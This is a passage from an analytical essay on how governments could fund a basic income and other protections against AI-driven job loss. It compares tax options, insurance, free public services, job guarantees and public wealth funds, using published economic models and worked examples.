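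Both tax rates are realistic. *Simulating a Post-Automation Economy* (Wossnig, 2026) notes that taxes take about a third of the cost of employing someone across the OECD countries. *How Might Fiscal Policy Respond to the Rise of Artificial Intelligence?* (Dynan, Elmendorf and Sheiner, 2026) estimates that the US government would collect about 15% of the income AI generated for owners of capital, such as shares and machines. It assumes that half of this income would come from new investments, which are taxed at about 10%, and half from existing assets and unusually high profits, which are taxed at 28%. Subtracting 4 points for evasion from the 19% average gives 15%. If that income went to workers in the richest fifth of households, the government would collect 25.9% of it.

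If the country in the example taxed profits at 30% too, it would lose no tax revenue when income shifted from wages to profits. Faster growth could also close the gap, but output would have to rise by 28% if all the extra output went to the owners.

For the United States, Dynan and colleagues find that growth could more than make up for moderate displacement. In their most disruptive scenario, AI adds 1 percentage point a year to productivity growth for 30 years, the number of workers falls by 6%, and all the additional income goes to capital owners in the top fifth. Federal debt still rises from 101% of GDP to about 126%, but that is 49 percentage points below the 175% officially projected. If workers in the top fifth shared the additional income, debt would be 94 points lower than projected.

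This is good evidence that AI need not bankrupt a government that relies on wage taxes, but the scenario leaves most people in work and includes no basic income. Much of the improvement also comes from government spending growing more slowly than the economy. In a milder scenario, where AI reduces debt by 39% of GDP, 30 of those 39 points come from lower spending relative to GDP. A government that wanted pensioners and displaced workers to share in the growth would lose much of that saving.

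If workers' share of income kept falling, raising the tax on the remaining wages would eventually stop working. Korinek and Lockwood (2026), in *Public finance in the age of AI*, calculate the most that a tax on wages could raise:

Maximum revenue as a share of output = labour share ÷ (1 + ε × labour share)

A tax on wages can raise a smaller share of output as the labour share, the part of national income that goes to workers, falls. Suppose ε, which measures how much less people work when they keep less of their pay, is 0.5. If workers receive two thirds of national income, the government can raise up to 50% of output by taxing wages. If they receive a tenth, it can raise at most 9.5%, and only with a tax rate of 95%. That is less than the 11% of GDP that $12,000 for every American adult would cost. AI might make the economy so large that 9.5% of it exceeded everything the government collects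 today, but the tax still could not fund that payment if it grew in step with the economy.

### How productive would AI have to be?

*When Do AI Gains Become Broadly Shareable?* (Nayebi, 2026) uses a model with five main variables to estimate how productive AI would have to become before income from automation could fund a payment costing 11% of GDP.

| Symbol | Meaning | Value for the United States |
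|---|---|---|
| γ | How productive machines are at the tasks they can do, compared with automation before AI | To be calculated |
| R | Capital's share of national income | Depends on γ |
| c | Share of that income spent on running costs, such as computing, energy and safety | 60% |
| Θ | Public capture share: the part of what remains that reaches the government | 14.5% |
| σ | How easily one task can substitute for another | 0.66 |

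Machines can do 42% of tasks in the model, and AI makes them better at those tasks without adding new ones. As they improve, capital's share of income rises. With the American values for the capital stock and general efficiency, the relationship is roughly:

R = 0.14 × γ^(1/σ)

The government can fund the payment if its share of capital income, after running costs, is at least 11% of GDP:

Θ × (1 − c) × R ≥ 0.11

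Each dollar of capital income leaves 40 cents after running costs. At today's capture share of 14.5%, the government collects 5.8 cents of that. The two equations then give a γ of about 5.6, so machines would have to be 5.6 times as productive as before AI. If the government captured 33%, it would collect 13.2 cents per dollar, and the required γ would fall to about 3.2. Capturing everything would lower it only to about 1.6. Nayebi therefore argues that moving from low to moderate capture matters more than full nationalisation.

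The argument is sound, but the figure of 5.6 is wrong. Raising 11% of GDP at 5.8 cents per dollar would require capital income of 190% of GDP, and it can't exceed 100%. With these running costs, a government that captures 14.5% could never fund the payment this way, however productive AI became; it would have to capture at least 27.5%. Nayebi also calculates thresholds using other countries' corporate tax rates, but only Japan's, at 29.7%, is high enough. The rates in Singapore, Sweden, Norway and the United Arab Emirates are too low. The share the government captures therefore matters even more than the paper suggests.

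The figure of 3.2 is possible, but it corresponds to an economy in which capital receives 83% of national income, compared with Korinek and Lockwood's estimate of about a third today. The model also fits today's economy poorly, since it gives capital only 14% when γ is 1.

Some of the other assumptions make the payment look too hard to fund. The 60% for running costs draws on estimates for OpenAI but is applied to income from every kind of machine. If running costs were zero, the 14.5% capture share would be enough once γ reached about 3. The model also leaves out taxes on wages and consumption. Two further assumptions make the payment look too easy to fund. One is that all the captured money can go to the new payment, although corporate tax already pays for other things. The other is that companies will invest just as much when the government takes more.

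A smaller payment avoids the impossible result. If the payment cost 5% of GDP, or about $5,500 per adult, the required γ would be 3.3 at today's capture share and 1.9 at a share of 33%.

### Why a fixed payment would fall behind

Growiec and colleagues warn that a fixed payment would soon become irrelevant in a fast-growing economy. If the population stayed the same, a payment that costs 11% of GDP today would cost about 6% after 30 years of 2% growth, and 0.6% after 30 years of 10% growth.

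Raising the payment only with inflation would preserve what it buys, but recipients would fall further below the average income as the economy grew. After 30 years of 10% annual real growth, the average income would be 17 times as high, while theirs would be unchanged. This could hurt even recipients who don't mind inequality, because richer people could outbid them for scarce homes.

Growiec and colleagues suggest tying the payment to total output or to capital income instead. If a tax on capital income funded the payment, revenue and payments would rise together. Both would fall in a recession, so the government would need a reserve or a guaranteed minimum.

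The harder problem is political, since the researchers expect capital owners to lobby for a payment that grows more slowly than their own income. Finance ministers would be tempted to agree, since in much of the American projection debt falls because benefits grow more slowly than the economy. A law passed before the growth began could raise the payment automatically, though a later government could repeal it.

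### Which taxes could replace taxes on wages?

Economists judge taxes on capital partly by whether they discourage useful investment. Suppose a data centre earns 12% a year, but the investor would have built it for 5%. The 5% is the normal return, and the other 7 points are economic rent. A tax on the rent leaves the data centre worth building, but a tax on the normal return might not. Korinek and Lockwood therefore recommend taxing rents heavily, but acknowledge that rents are hard to identify. For example, part of an AI company's huge profit may be a reward for taking a risk that ruined its competitors, rather than rent.

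| Tax | Possible revenue | Main way to avoid it | Effect on investment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Corporate profits | About 1.8% of US GDP in 2024 | Reporting profits in a low-tax country | Discourages it, unless normal returns are exempt |
| Capital gains | Could be much higher, since the effective US rate is about 9% for the top fifth | Not selling | Discourages some saving |
| Consumption | 11% of GDP at a rate of about 16.5% | Unreported sales and doing more at home | Little, if the rate stays the same |
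| AI use or tokens | Small at the rates proposed so far | Changing what counts as a token, or using foreign models | Discourages business use, unless only final customers pay |
| Land | Less than 5% of national income | Disputing the valuation | Almost none |

#### Consumption

Korinek and Lockwood favour consumption taxes while AI is replacing workers but people still buy most of what the economy produces. They reason that, unlike a tax on investment gains, a consumption tax doesn't reduce the reward for saving. For example, someone with $100 might be able to spend it now or invest it and have $200 later. With a 25% tax on purchases, she could buy goods worth $80 now or $160 later, so waiting would still double what she gets. If the government instead took half her investment gain, she would have only $150 later.

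A consumption tax also applies when rich people spend wealth they already have. American consumption is about two thirds of national income, so a tax of 37.5% could replace all existing taxes. By the same arithmetic, 16.5% would fund the $12,000 payment. Both figures assume that people don't change their behaviour and that the government can tax all consumption, including rent and medical care. In Daruich and Fernández's simulation, where the payment was larger relative to the economy, the consumption tax had to rise by 36 percentage points.

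Consumption taxes don't cover work that people do for themselves. A high tax raises the price of a restaurant meal but doesn't apply to the hour someone spends cooking, and people without jobs would have more time to cook, repair things and look after children. The revenue can also arrive too late. A billionaire who reinvests everything pays no consumption tax until she spends the money, while displaced workers need an income immediately.

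The tax would fail altogether if AI systems came to control most of the economy and used its output to build more AI. Korinek and Lockwood argue that governments would then have to tax AI capital directly. In a simple version of their model, the best tax rate is about 4% a year, which is the rate at which people are commonly thought to discount the future.

#### Profits and capital gains

Taxes on companies and shareholders more directly target the people likely to gain from AI. Dario Amodei of Anthropic supports progressive taxation and has warned billionaires that if they oppose a good version, "they'll inevitably get a bad version designed by a mob" (quoted by Dynan and colleagues).

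Americans pay capital gains tax only when they sell an asset, and their heirs never pay it on gains made before the owner's death. Someone whose AI shares rise by $1 billion can therefore owe no tax on the gain. Dynan and colleagues cite an estimate that Californian billionaires paid 0.2% of their wealth a year in individual income tax from 2023 to 2025. Taxing gains at death would close part of this gap, and officials would not have to value every private company each year, as they would under a wealth tax.

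#### AI use

Several American proposals would tax AI itself. The businessman Mark Cuban wants AI companies to pay a tax on each token, the small piece of text that a language model processes. Dave Friedman, whose objections Wossnig summarizes, argues that companies decide how to divide text into tokens, so they could reduce the count without changing the service. He adds that token prices have fallen roughly 200-fold a year, so a fixed charge that was small at first could soon be many times the price of a token.

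Amodei has suggested a levy of about 3% on revenue from AI models, according to Wossnig. Revenue is harder to manipulate than a token count, but a 3% levy would not fund a basic income. Paying every American adult $12,000 would cost $3.2 trillion, and the levy would raise that much only if AI companies had about $107 trillion in yearly revenue, more than three times US GDP. It could pay for retraining or temporary help.

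Korinek and Lockwood would tax AI services only when the final customer buys them. A firm that replaced its accountants with AI would pay no tax on the software, and the government would collect the tax when people bought the firm's products. This avoids discouraging useful automation, but it would not suit anyone who wants the tax to slow layoffs.

*Economic Governance of Autonomous Agents and Robots* (Syed, Akarma and colleagues, 2026) proposes a charge that rises when a firm replaces workers and falls when it trains them. The government would have to estimate how much of each task's value came from people and how much from machines. Firms would have a strong incentive to dispute those estimates, and the researchers have not yet tested the system.

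The choice of tax also matters for automatic schemes like Alex Bores's AI Dividend, which would start paying out once the economy crossed set thresholds. A payroll tax would suit such schemes poorly because its revenue would fall just as the payments began. Taxes on consumption or AI sales would be a more reliable source of revenue.

#### Land

Land is a possible tax base because nobody can move it abroad or produce less of it in response to a tax, and its owners might gain a great deal if AI made other goods cheap. But Growiec and colleagues cite an estimate that all natural resources earn less than 5% of national income. Even a tax that took all of this income would raise less than half the cost of the $12,000 payment, so a land tax could only supplement a larger one unless land's share of income rose sharply.

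### Income tax or AI profits?

Wossnig simulates a Britain-like economy of 2,000 people in which robots replace routine workers and AI replaces office workers. Foreign companies own the AI and charge well above their costs. This economic rent leaves the country as licence fees worth about 13% of its output.

In one simulation, the government pays a benefit to people who lose their jobs to automation. Unemployment settles between 10% and 20% if the economy creates a fair number of new tasks, and approaches half the workforce if it creates none. The government has little wealth net of its debts when income tax alone funds the benefit. If it also taxes AI sales and licence fees, it builds up assets worth more than twice the country's yearly output.

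Adding two taxes will nearly always improve a budget, so that comparison says little by itself. The revenue from each tax is more informative.

| Tax in the simulation | Revenue as a share of output |
|---|---|
| Corporate tax alone | About 0% |
| Adding a 15% tax on income from robots | 1.5% |
| Adding a 10% levy on AI revenue | 3.7% |
| Adding a 30% tax on licence fees sent abroad | 4.0% |
| Robot tax and AI levy together, with the computers located at home | 5.2% |

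Corporate tax raises almost nothing because companies deduct the licence fees from their taxable profits. The robot tax is hard to avoid, but competition keeps profits from robots low, so it raises little too. The AI levy raises much more, but even the combination in the last row raises less than half of the 11% of GDP needed for a payment like the American one.

AI companies might also respond to taxes on AI by supplying less of it. In a version of the model where they do, the taxes reduce output by about a fifth, but revenue still rises with the tax rate.

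These results depend on AI companies continuing to charge far more than their costs. When Wossnig wrote in June 2026, the leading laboratories were still losing money, and Chinese companies were giving away strong models that anyone could run. If such competition pushed prices down to costs, customers would benefit but there would be little rent to tax. Nayebi likewise points out that breaking up an AI monopoly can reduce the profits that would have paid for a basic income.

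Growiec and colleagues assume nearly the opposite, that AI software will become abundant while computers and robots remain scarce and their owners receive most of the income. A tax on AI services would then raise less and less revenue, and governments would have to tax hardware and other capital.

Nobody can yet tell which forecast is right, which is a good reason not to rely on a tax that covers only AI software. A consumption tax would raise money under either forecast, as long as the owners eventually spent their profits on themselves. A tax on profits would too, if companies could not move their profits abroad.

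### Countries that import their AI

A country can lose jobs to AI without hosting any of the companies that profit from it. In Wossnig's simulation, the AI's foreign owners use their untaxed income to buy local businesses and eventually own about 70% of the country's capital. The levy on AI revenue limits their share to about 50%, and the tax on licence fees limits it to about 40%. A domestic wealth tax does not cover the AI itself, because its owners live abroad.

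The 70% figure applies if the owners reinvest all their income in the country. If they took it home as goods, they would own none of the country's capital, but lower investment would leave output at least a quarter lower. The country loses either way, though standard figures might not show it. Wossnig notes, as do Growiec and colleagues, that inequality within a country can fall when its AI profits go abroad, simply because the richest winners live elsewhere.

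#### Taxing AI where customers use it

The case for cross-border taxation is that the importing country supplies the customers, bears the cost of the layoffs, and can collect the tax. In the simulation, a levy on AI sales in Britain raises the same amount whether the servers are in London or Oregon.

Companies could still avoid some tax by reporting British sales in a low-tax country. Under a combination of AI taxes, this reduces revenue from 7.6% of output to 5.3%. The 30% tax on licence fees would also be hard to introduce because tax treaties usually set much lower limits.

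The strongest practical objection to digital taxes is that the United States may retaliate. It regards them as discrimination against its companies and has threatened tariffs in response. Canada has repealed its tax and India has dropped a similar levy, according to Wossnig. A dominant AI company could also pass much of the tax on to local customers through higher prices. A government could instead support free, openly available AI models, which would lower prices without provoking a trade dispute but would raise no money for a basic income.

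#### A global payment

A tax on local AI sales would do little for the countries that may need the revenue most. Suppose an American bank replaces a call centre in the Philippines with AI. The Philippines loses the jobs, but the bank buys and uses the AI in the United States, so the Philippines has no sale to tax. The displaced workers would need money from abroad.

Nayebi argues that an AI company's home country has no exclusive moral claim to the company's profits, because workers, users and people whose data trained the models live all over the world. A global payment of $22.50 a month to every adult, the amount in GiveDirectly's Kenyan trial, would cost about $1.6 trillion a year. That is a little over 1% of world output, and half the cost of $12,000 for every American adult. The payment would cover basic needs in rural Kenya but almost nothing in London.

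The main difficulty with sharing AI profits between countries is getting anyone to pay. There is no world government to tax AI companies, and countries that host them could attract more by staying out of an international agreement. The United States would have to contribute a lot, and its voters would be asked to send money abroad while AI was also eliminating American jobs. An agreement would be easier to reach before the profits arrived, but governments would then have to promise a share of money that might never exist.

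## Would insurance, public services, guaranteed jobs or shared ownership work better?

A basic income of $12,000 for every American adult would send most of its money to people who still had jobs and replace only a fifth of a lost $60,000 salary. Politicians and economists have proposed four other ways to protect people from AI job loss. Insurance pays people who lose their jobs. Universal basic services give everyone free access to things like healthcare, childcare and housing. A job guarantee offers public work to anyone who wants it. Shared ownership gives people a stake in the companies that profit from AI.

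The table compares an example of each alternative with the basic income. It assumes that one American worker in five, or 33 million people, has lost a $60,000 job.

| Policy | Who benefits | Gross cost per year | Share of the lost salary replaced | Scenario it suits best |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic income of $12,000 | Every adult | $3.2 trillion | 20% | Any, but only on top of other income |
| Insurance at half of previous pay | People who recently lost a job | $1 trillion | 50%, until the benefit runs out | Temporary unemployment |
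| Free childcare for under-fives | Families who use it | Up to $0.24 trillion | None, but bills are lower | Temporary unemployment, or lasting job loss for a minority |
| Guaranteed job at $25 an hour | People who are able to work | At least $1.7 trillion | 87% | Lasting job loss for a minority |
| Public fund that pays $12,000 | Every adult | None once the fund holds about $80 trillion | 20% | Loss of most paid work |

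### Insurance for people who lose their jobs

Insurance is cheap when few people need it. If 2 million people each lost a $60,000 job and were out of work for a year, paying them half their old salary would cost $60 billion, less than 2% of the gross cost of the basic income. Insurance would stay cheaper until about 107 million people, nearly two thirds of American workers, were claiming it. That number would be lower if insurance were compared with the basic income's net cost.

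America's existing unemployment insurance is much less generous than this. Most states pay for at most 26 weeks, and many cap the weekly benefit well below half the weekly pay of someone earning $60,000 a year. The rules also exclude self-employed and gig workers, whom Congress covered only temporarily during the pandemic, and most new entrants to the labour market, according to Equitable Growth. Its *Why Unemployment Insurance Alone Is Not Enough in the AI Era* adds that claims in 2026 did not rise when unemployment did, which suggests that many people who lose their jobs never receive the benefit.

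In October 2026, Senate Democrats introduced a bill to set national minimum unemployment benefits and cover more kinds of workers. Benefits could last 52 weeks once unemployment reached 8.5%, according to *Unemployment benefits would get boost under new bill linked to AI fears* (Blake, 2026). With unemployment at 4%, roughly 7.5 million more people would have to be out of work to reach that threshold, and people who give up looking aren't counted as unemployed. AI could therefore eliminate several office occupations without triggering the longer benefits.

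#### Rebuilding the system

The labour economist Kathryn Anne Edwards would replace the whole system rather than extend it. In a 2026 column for Bloomberg, she describes it as 53 separate state and territory programmes whose guarantee of security comes with the caveat "If you lose your job, don't live in North Carolina." Her national system would have three tiers:

- For the first six to eight weeks, anyone without a job gets a generous benefit, with almost no questions asked.
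- For up to six months, the benefit is lower and the person meets an employment counsellor.
- After six months, the person enters a long-term programme that combines cash with training or education.

People who quit or were fired would qualify too, so employers would no longer influence who gets the money. Each tier could last longer when jobs were scarce, or for older workers, who usually take longer to find work.

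One concern is that people would stay unemployed for longer. Edwards cites research from the Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco, which found that even an extra $600 a week during the pandemic did not stop people taking jobs. She argues that this is because a few months of benefits are worth very little compared with a permanent job. Her explanation is convincing for the first two tiers but less so for the third, where the money lasts longer and the job on offer may be much worse than the one the person lost.

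Edwards accepts that the third tier is the hard part. In a follow-up column, Edwards (2026) suggests that counsellors could offer help with moving to a city with more jobs, a small investment in a new business, or a temporary public job. She would also enrol people in Medicaid when they apply for unemployment benefits, so that they wouldn't face health insurance costs that could use up most of a basic income. The *AI Disruption Plan* from Third Way, a centrist think tank, puts training first and calls skills the most powerful defence against technological disruption. Edwards supports training but points out that it doesn't create jobs. If AI removed 20 accounting jobs for every care job it left open, teaching all 20 accountants to be carers would still leave 19 without work.

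Edwards does not estimate what her system would cost. She would fund it through a payroll tax on workers and employers, which would raise less money as wages disappeared.

#### Topping up a worse-paid job

Many displaced workers find new jobs that pay less, and their unemployment benefit stops as soon as they start. Wage insurance then covers part of the difference between their old and new pay. If a New Orleans office administrator lost her $41,680 salary and took a restaurant job at $26,960, insurance that covered half of the $14,720 difference would pay her $7,360 a year and bring her income to 82% of her old salary. A $12,000 basic income would bring it to 93%, before the tax to fund it, but the government would also have to pay everyone else.

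The United States has tried wage insurance on a small scale. Trade Adjustment Assistance, a federal programme for people who lost their jobs to imports, paid some workers over 50 half the gap between their old and new wages, up to $10,000 over two years. These payments got people back to work faster and saved the government more than they cost, according to *Ioana Marinescu on insuring workers*. Because wage insurance pays only people who take a job, it encourages them to accept one sooner. They then start paying tax and stop claiming benefits.

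*Wage insurance* (2016), by the economist Robert Litan, presented the policy as something both American parties could support. His *A detailed, affordable plan for transition insurance in the AI era* (October 2026) sets out details and costs for protecting workers from disruption by AI. The cost of such insurance depends mainly on how many people claim it and for how long. As an illustration that doesn't use Litan's terms, suppose a million people a year started claiming the administrator's $7,360 a year, and each claimed it for two years. The government would then be paying 2 million people at a time, at a cost of about $15 billion a year. Ten times that would still be less than 5% of the gross cost of the basic income. But wage insurance pays nothing to people who can't find any job.

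#### Marinescu's two-part design

*Resilient by Design* (Marinescu, 2025) proposes combining insurance for workers displaced by AI with a small cash payment to everyone. The "AI Adjustment Insurance" would provide longer unemployment benefits, retraining and wage insurance, while a tax on the digital sector would fund the cash payment, called a "Digital Dividend". If AI raises unemployment only temporarily, the insurance would provide most of the support. If jobs become scarce for good, the government would raise the dividend until it became a real income guarantee. Marinescu thinks worries about discouraging work would matter much less by then.

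Combining insurance with a dividend does better on the four tests than either would alone. The insurance replaces a large share of the earnings of people who have just lost their jobs, and the dividend reaches people without a work record. Starting with a small dividend also limits spending. Paying every adult $50 a month would cost $160 billion a year, about a twentieth of the cost of paying $1,000 a month.

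Raising it twentyfold would be much harder than starting it. The government would already have everyone's bank details, but it would need 20 times the revenue, and the digital sector might not be large enough to supply that much. Someone would also have to decide when jobs had become scarce for good. Unemployment is a poor signal, and wages might be a better one. In a model by Marinescu and the neuroscientist Konrad Kording, wages can start to fall once AI does about a third of the tasks that require intelligence, which could happen while most people still had jobs.

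#### How can a worker prove that AI took the job?

Marinescu's insurance and the separate scheme proposed in AI Frontiers' *We Need a New Kind of Insurance for AI Job Loss* are both for workers displaced by AI, so somebody has to decide which workers those are.

Trade Adjustment Assistance had the same problem, since workers had to show that trade had contributed to their layoff. Equitable Growth's *Lessons from past trade adjustment policies to support displaced workers* (2026) reports that the programme failed to reach many of the people it was meant for. Solon and Gramm argue in the Wall Street Journal article *Government Won't Help the AI Job Transition* that such safety nets have failed before and could leave millions of workers idle. The programme's poor overall reach supports their point about past failure, but the wage insurance results count against their warning about idle workers.

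Job losses from AI would be harder to trace than those from imports. If an accounting firm loses a tenth of its clients, buys new software in the same month and dismisses 20 people, the software may have replaced ten of them, but nobody can say which ten. A firm that never uses AI may close because a competitor does. A graduate who is never hired has no layoff to point to. Employers' explanations would not settle the matter, because they may exaggerate the role of AI now to impress investors and would deny it if admitting it cost them money.

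The first American payments specifically for people harmed by AI began in March 2026. The pilot, which has the same name as Alex Bores's AI Dividend proposal, gives $1,000 a month for a year to 25 to 50 workers who have lost pay, jobs or opportunities to AI. It does not meet BIEN's definition of a basic income (BIEN, 2026). The worker advocacy group What We Will runs the pilot with the AI Commons Project, part of the Fund for Guaranteed Income (Gizmodo, *A program is now sending basic income payments to AI impacted workers*). According to Moneywise, the Fund's director, Nick Salazar, said the programme combines cash with retraining because learning to work with AI takes time, money and connections.

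The organisers began with $300,000, enough to pay 25 people for a year, and hoped to distribute $3 million in 2026 by pressing AI companies to contribute. The pilot has no final results yet, because the first participants will not finish their year until 2027. Those results will be little help in judging whether people find work faster, because even with a control group of 50, chance alone could leave the two groups' employment rates 20 percentage points apart. The participants' accounts of what they did with the money could still be useful in designing a larger programme. A government would need a rule for choosing recipients that works for millions of people, because it could not select them by deciding whose stories it believes, as a charity can with 50.

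The simplest rule is to insure every job loss, whatever the cause. The Argument's *Don't get fancy with your labor market fixes for AI* favours strengthening ordinary unemployment insurance, and Edwards's system also covers every job loss. This costs more because it also pays people who lost their jobs for reasons other than AI. But those people need the money just as much, and claimants don't have to work out why their employer laid them off.

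### Free services instead of cash

Edwards rejects UBI as "both deeply conservative and profoundly inadequate" in her Miami Herald article *AI anxiety won't be eased by universal basic income*. She wants the government to enrol every American in Medicaid by default and to fund free childcare, which seven states are already expanding. In Britain, researchers at University College London popularised the term "universal basic services" in 2017. They estimated that giving people in need free housing and food, and everyone free buses and internet access, would cost about £42 billion a year, or 2.3% of GDP.

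The usual argument for services is that they cost less than giving people enough cash to buy them. Much of that saving comes from spending money only where there is a need. Suppose 20 of a town's 100 adults need a childcare place at the American average of $13,184. Buying those places costs about $264,000, while giving every adult enough money for one costs $1.3 million. But paying cash to only the 20 parents would also cost about $264,000. The British estimate is low for the same reason, because the housing and food it includes would not go to everyone.

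Services have other advantages over targeted cash. Nobody knows in advance who will need an operation, so a payment based on average costs leaves healthy people with money to spare and sick people with unpaid bills. A large public buyer can also bargain for lower prices. Government building adds to the supply of homes, whereas cash lets tenants bid against one another for existing ones. And if care becomes more expensive as other goods get cheaper, a family with a guaranteed childcare place keeps it and the government pays the higher cost, but a family with a fixed payment may not be able to afford a place.

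Defenders of cash reply that people know best what they need. A mother whose parents look after her child gains nothing from a free nursery place, but she could use the money it costs. The value of free services also varies widely between households. In the New Orleans budgets, free healthcare and childcare would save the single parent $17,800 a year, more than a $12,000 basic income would give her. They would save the single adult only $3,200, or about $10,000 if she would otherwise be paying to stay on her former employer's health plan. A homeowner who lost his job would gain nothing from free social housing unless he gave up his house.

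The argument that cash lets people choose what to buy is stronger for food and housing than for healthcare, because people want very different homes, but few want to have to choose between buying insulin and paying rent.

Free services don't replace lost earnings, so nobody could live on them alone. They work best alongside cash. A payment at the poverty line would cover 34% of the New Orleans single parent's full budget, but 48% of what remained if healthcare and childcare were free. Free childcare suits temporary unemployment and lasting job loss that affects a minority of workers, because parents may need to retrain. It is also affordable. A full-time place for each of the roughly 18 million American children under five would cost about $240 billion a year at the average price, and the actual cost would be lower because many families would not use one.

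### A guaranteed job

In October 2026, the Democratic congresswoman Ayanna Pressley reintroduced a resolution for a federal job guarantee. Local authorities and groups would run the jobs, which would pay at least $25 an hour, according to Main Street Independent's *AI job-loss warnings renew interest in a federal job guarantee* (2026). Such a resolution states a goal but does not create or fund jobs. The Hill reports that Senator Elizabeth Warren has also called for a jobs guarantee, along with free education and apprenticeships.

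Full-time work at $25 an hour pays $52,000 a year. That is 25% more than the New Orleans office administrator used to earn and 69% of the finance worker's old salary, so the job guarantee replaces more lost earnings than any other policy here. Wages for 33 million people would cost $1.7 trillion a year, before the cost of managers, tools and buildings.

The cost could be much higher, because people who already have jobs would apply too. Half of American jobs paid less than $23.80 an hour in May 2024, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics. Restaurants in New Orleans typically pay about $13, so they would have to nearly double their wages or lose their staff. Some supporters want to put this pressure on low-paying employers, but the guarantee would change pay for half of American jobs in order to help the people AI had displaced. A lower guaranteed wage would avoid that but replace less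 of an office worker's salary.

Congressman Greg Casar, who wants to fund public jobs with a tax on AI, argues that "there is no shortage of useful work that we need humans to do", such as caring for older people, repairing infrastructure and teaching. His model is the Works Progress Administration of the 1930s. It employed about 3.3 million people at its peak, a tenth of the number in this example, and a lot of them did construction work that needed little training. A laid-off accountant would need training before starting work as a teacher. People who are too ill to work, or who care for relatives full-time, would need another source of income.

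The more basic objection is that AI may be able to do the guaranteed jobs too. If a robot can repair a road for the equivalent of $10 an hour, a government that pays a person $25 for the same work is spending an extra $15 an hour just to give that person a job. The guarantee is then closer to a basic income that people have to work to receive, and the case for it depends on whether people value work for reasons other than pay. The objection doesn't apply to every job, because many patients and parents will prefer a human carer even if a machine is just as good. There might be millions of such jobs, but probably not enough for most of the workforce. A job guarantee therefore suits lasting job loss among a minority of workers much better than the loss of most paid work.

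### Owning a share of the machines

If most income eventually goes to the owners of capital, people without jobs could be paid as owners. Through a public wealth fund, the government acquires and holds shares, bonds and property on citizens' behalf and pays them from the returns, much as Alaska does with its oil fund. Betsey Stevenson, an economist at the University of Michigan, compares a "digital dividend" from AI to Alaska's payments. She told the Ford School that the shared resource is "data, computation, and intellectual capital" that public and private investment built up over centuries.

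The size of the fund follows from one division:

Fund needed = yearly payments ÷ yearly return after inflation

To pay out $3.2 trillion a year from a 4% return, the fund would have to hold $80 trillion, which is nearly three times US GDP, or $300,000 per adult. Norway's oil fund is that large per person. It holds about $2 trillion for 5.6 million people, or roughly $350,000 each, although Norway spends the returns on its ordinary budget instead of sending them to citizens.

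Without oil revenue, building such a fund would take too long to help someone who loses a job in 2030. If the US government put 1% of today's GDP into one every year and reinvested all the returns at 4%, the fund would reach $80 trillion after about 63 years. If AI pushed returns up to 10%, the fund would need only $32 trillion, which it would reach in 26 years.

Taking shares directly from companies would be faster. Syed and colleagues propose that firms receiving large public research grants, computing resources or government contracts should hand over 1% to 5% of their equity. If companies worth $50 trillion in total each gave 5%, the fund would start with $2.5 trillion, and a 4% return would pay every adult about $375 a year. Much less would reach them in cash, because the returns would also fund insurance for displaced workers, education and public services.

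Waiting also reduces what a government can gain from buying shares. If investors already expect AI to make a company very profitable, its share price reflects that, and a government that buys at the market price gains only if profits turn out even higher. Buying before investors expected those profits would earn more, but nobody can do that reliably.

Shared ownership has two advantages over a fixed payment. Its returns rise with the profits from AI, so people who depend on those returns are less likely to fall behind as the economy grows. A fund can also buy shares abroad, so a country that imports all its AI can own part of the foreign companies that profit from it, even if it can't easily tax them.

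#### Shares for individuals

Universal basic capital gives assets to individuals instead of keeping them in a public fund. Giving every American adult a $10,000 portfolio would cost $2.7 trillion, and each portfolio would pay about $400 a year at a 4% return. Owners could also sell their portfolios, which might help those who needed money to start a business or move to another city. In the Kenyan trial, a lump sum did at least as well for new businesses as 12 years of monthly payments, which gives some support to this idea in poor countries. But people in financial trouble are the first to sell, so after a wave of layoffs, displaced workers might have sold their shares to the people who needed them least. The government could ban sales, but the policy would then work almost like a public fund.

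Sam Altman's proposals have moved toward shared ownership. In a 2016 blog post, described in OPB's *As new tech threatens jobs, Silicon Valley promotes no-strings cash aid* (2024), he supported plain cash payments, and he later helped fund the OpenResearch trial. His 2021 essay *Moore's Law for Everything* proposed a yearly tax of 2.5% on the value of large companies, paid in shares, and 2.5% on the value of land. Every adult would receive a yearly mix of money and shares, which he estimated would be worth about $13,500 within a decade. Payments could start immediately because the yearly tax would fund them, without first building up $80 trillion. In 2024 he suggested "universal basic compute", in which everyone would own a slice of an AI system's capacity that they could use, sell or give away. The slice would have to be a share of total capacity, because the price of AI computing has fallen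 so quickly that a fixed amount could soon be almost worthless.

In *Robots took most jobs insurance*, the economist Robin Hanson proposes a much cheaper option: assets that pay out only if machines take most jobs. Employers, cities or individuals could buy them in advance. He calculates that if the risk is 1% a year, insuring a $30,000 wage costs about $300 a year. But that covers only one year's pay, and covering 20 years of lost wages at 3% interest would cost nearly $4,500 a year. The insurer would also have to pay almost everyone at once, so it could pay only what its assets were worth at that point. Shares in companies that profit from automation would be well suited to backing the policy.

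### Would any of these policies slow the layoffs?

All of these policies help people after AI has displaced them. In *The AI Layoff Trap*, Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas (2026) ask whether these policies would also change how many people firms replace. In their model, firms automate so much that even their own profits suffer, and a universal basic income does not reduce this excess automation.

Suppose ten competing firms each employ someone on $60,000 whose job AI could do for $30,000. A laid-off worker recovers a quarter of her pay through a new job or benefits. She would have spent 80% of the $45,000 she loses, or $36,000, on the ten firms' products. The firm that lays her off saves $30,000 and loses only a tenth of that spending, or $3,600, because its competitors lose the rest, so it is $26,400 better off. Every firm has the same incentive, but once all ten have replaced a worker, each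 has saved $30,000 and lost $36,000 in sales. No firm holds back, because it would still lose sales when the others laid off workers and would save nothing.

The general version uses two formulas:

Spending lost per displaced worker: ℓ = λ(1 − η)w

Share of jobs each firm automates: (s − ℓ/N) ÷ k

Here w is the wage, η is the share of the wage that a displaced worker gets back, and λ is the share of income that workers spend on the firms' products. The saving per automated job is s, the number of firms is N, and k measures how quickly automation becomes harder as a firm does more of it. If the firms could act together, they would automate only (s − ℓ) ÷ k, because they would count all of the lost spending. Each firm bears less of that loss when it has more competitors, while a monopoly bears all of it and so automates the right amount.

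Neither formula includes a basic income. A basic income gives people more to spend, so every firm sells more. But a firm makes those extra sales whether or not it replaces its staff, so it still gains $26,400 from the layoff.

Insurance, by contrast, pays only people who lose their jobs. If it raised the share of pay they got back from a quarter to three quarters, lost spending would fall from $36,000 to $12,000 per worker. With all ten firms automating, each firm would be $18,000 better off instead of $6,000 worse off. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas count this as reducing the problem, and it does, by making layoffs less harmful. But it wouldn't save jobs. By their formula, firms would automate slightly more, since each would lose even less in sales.

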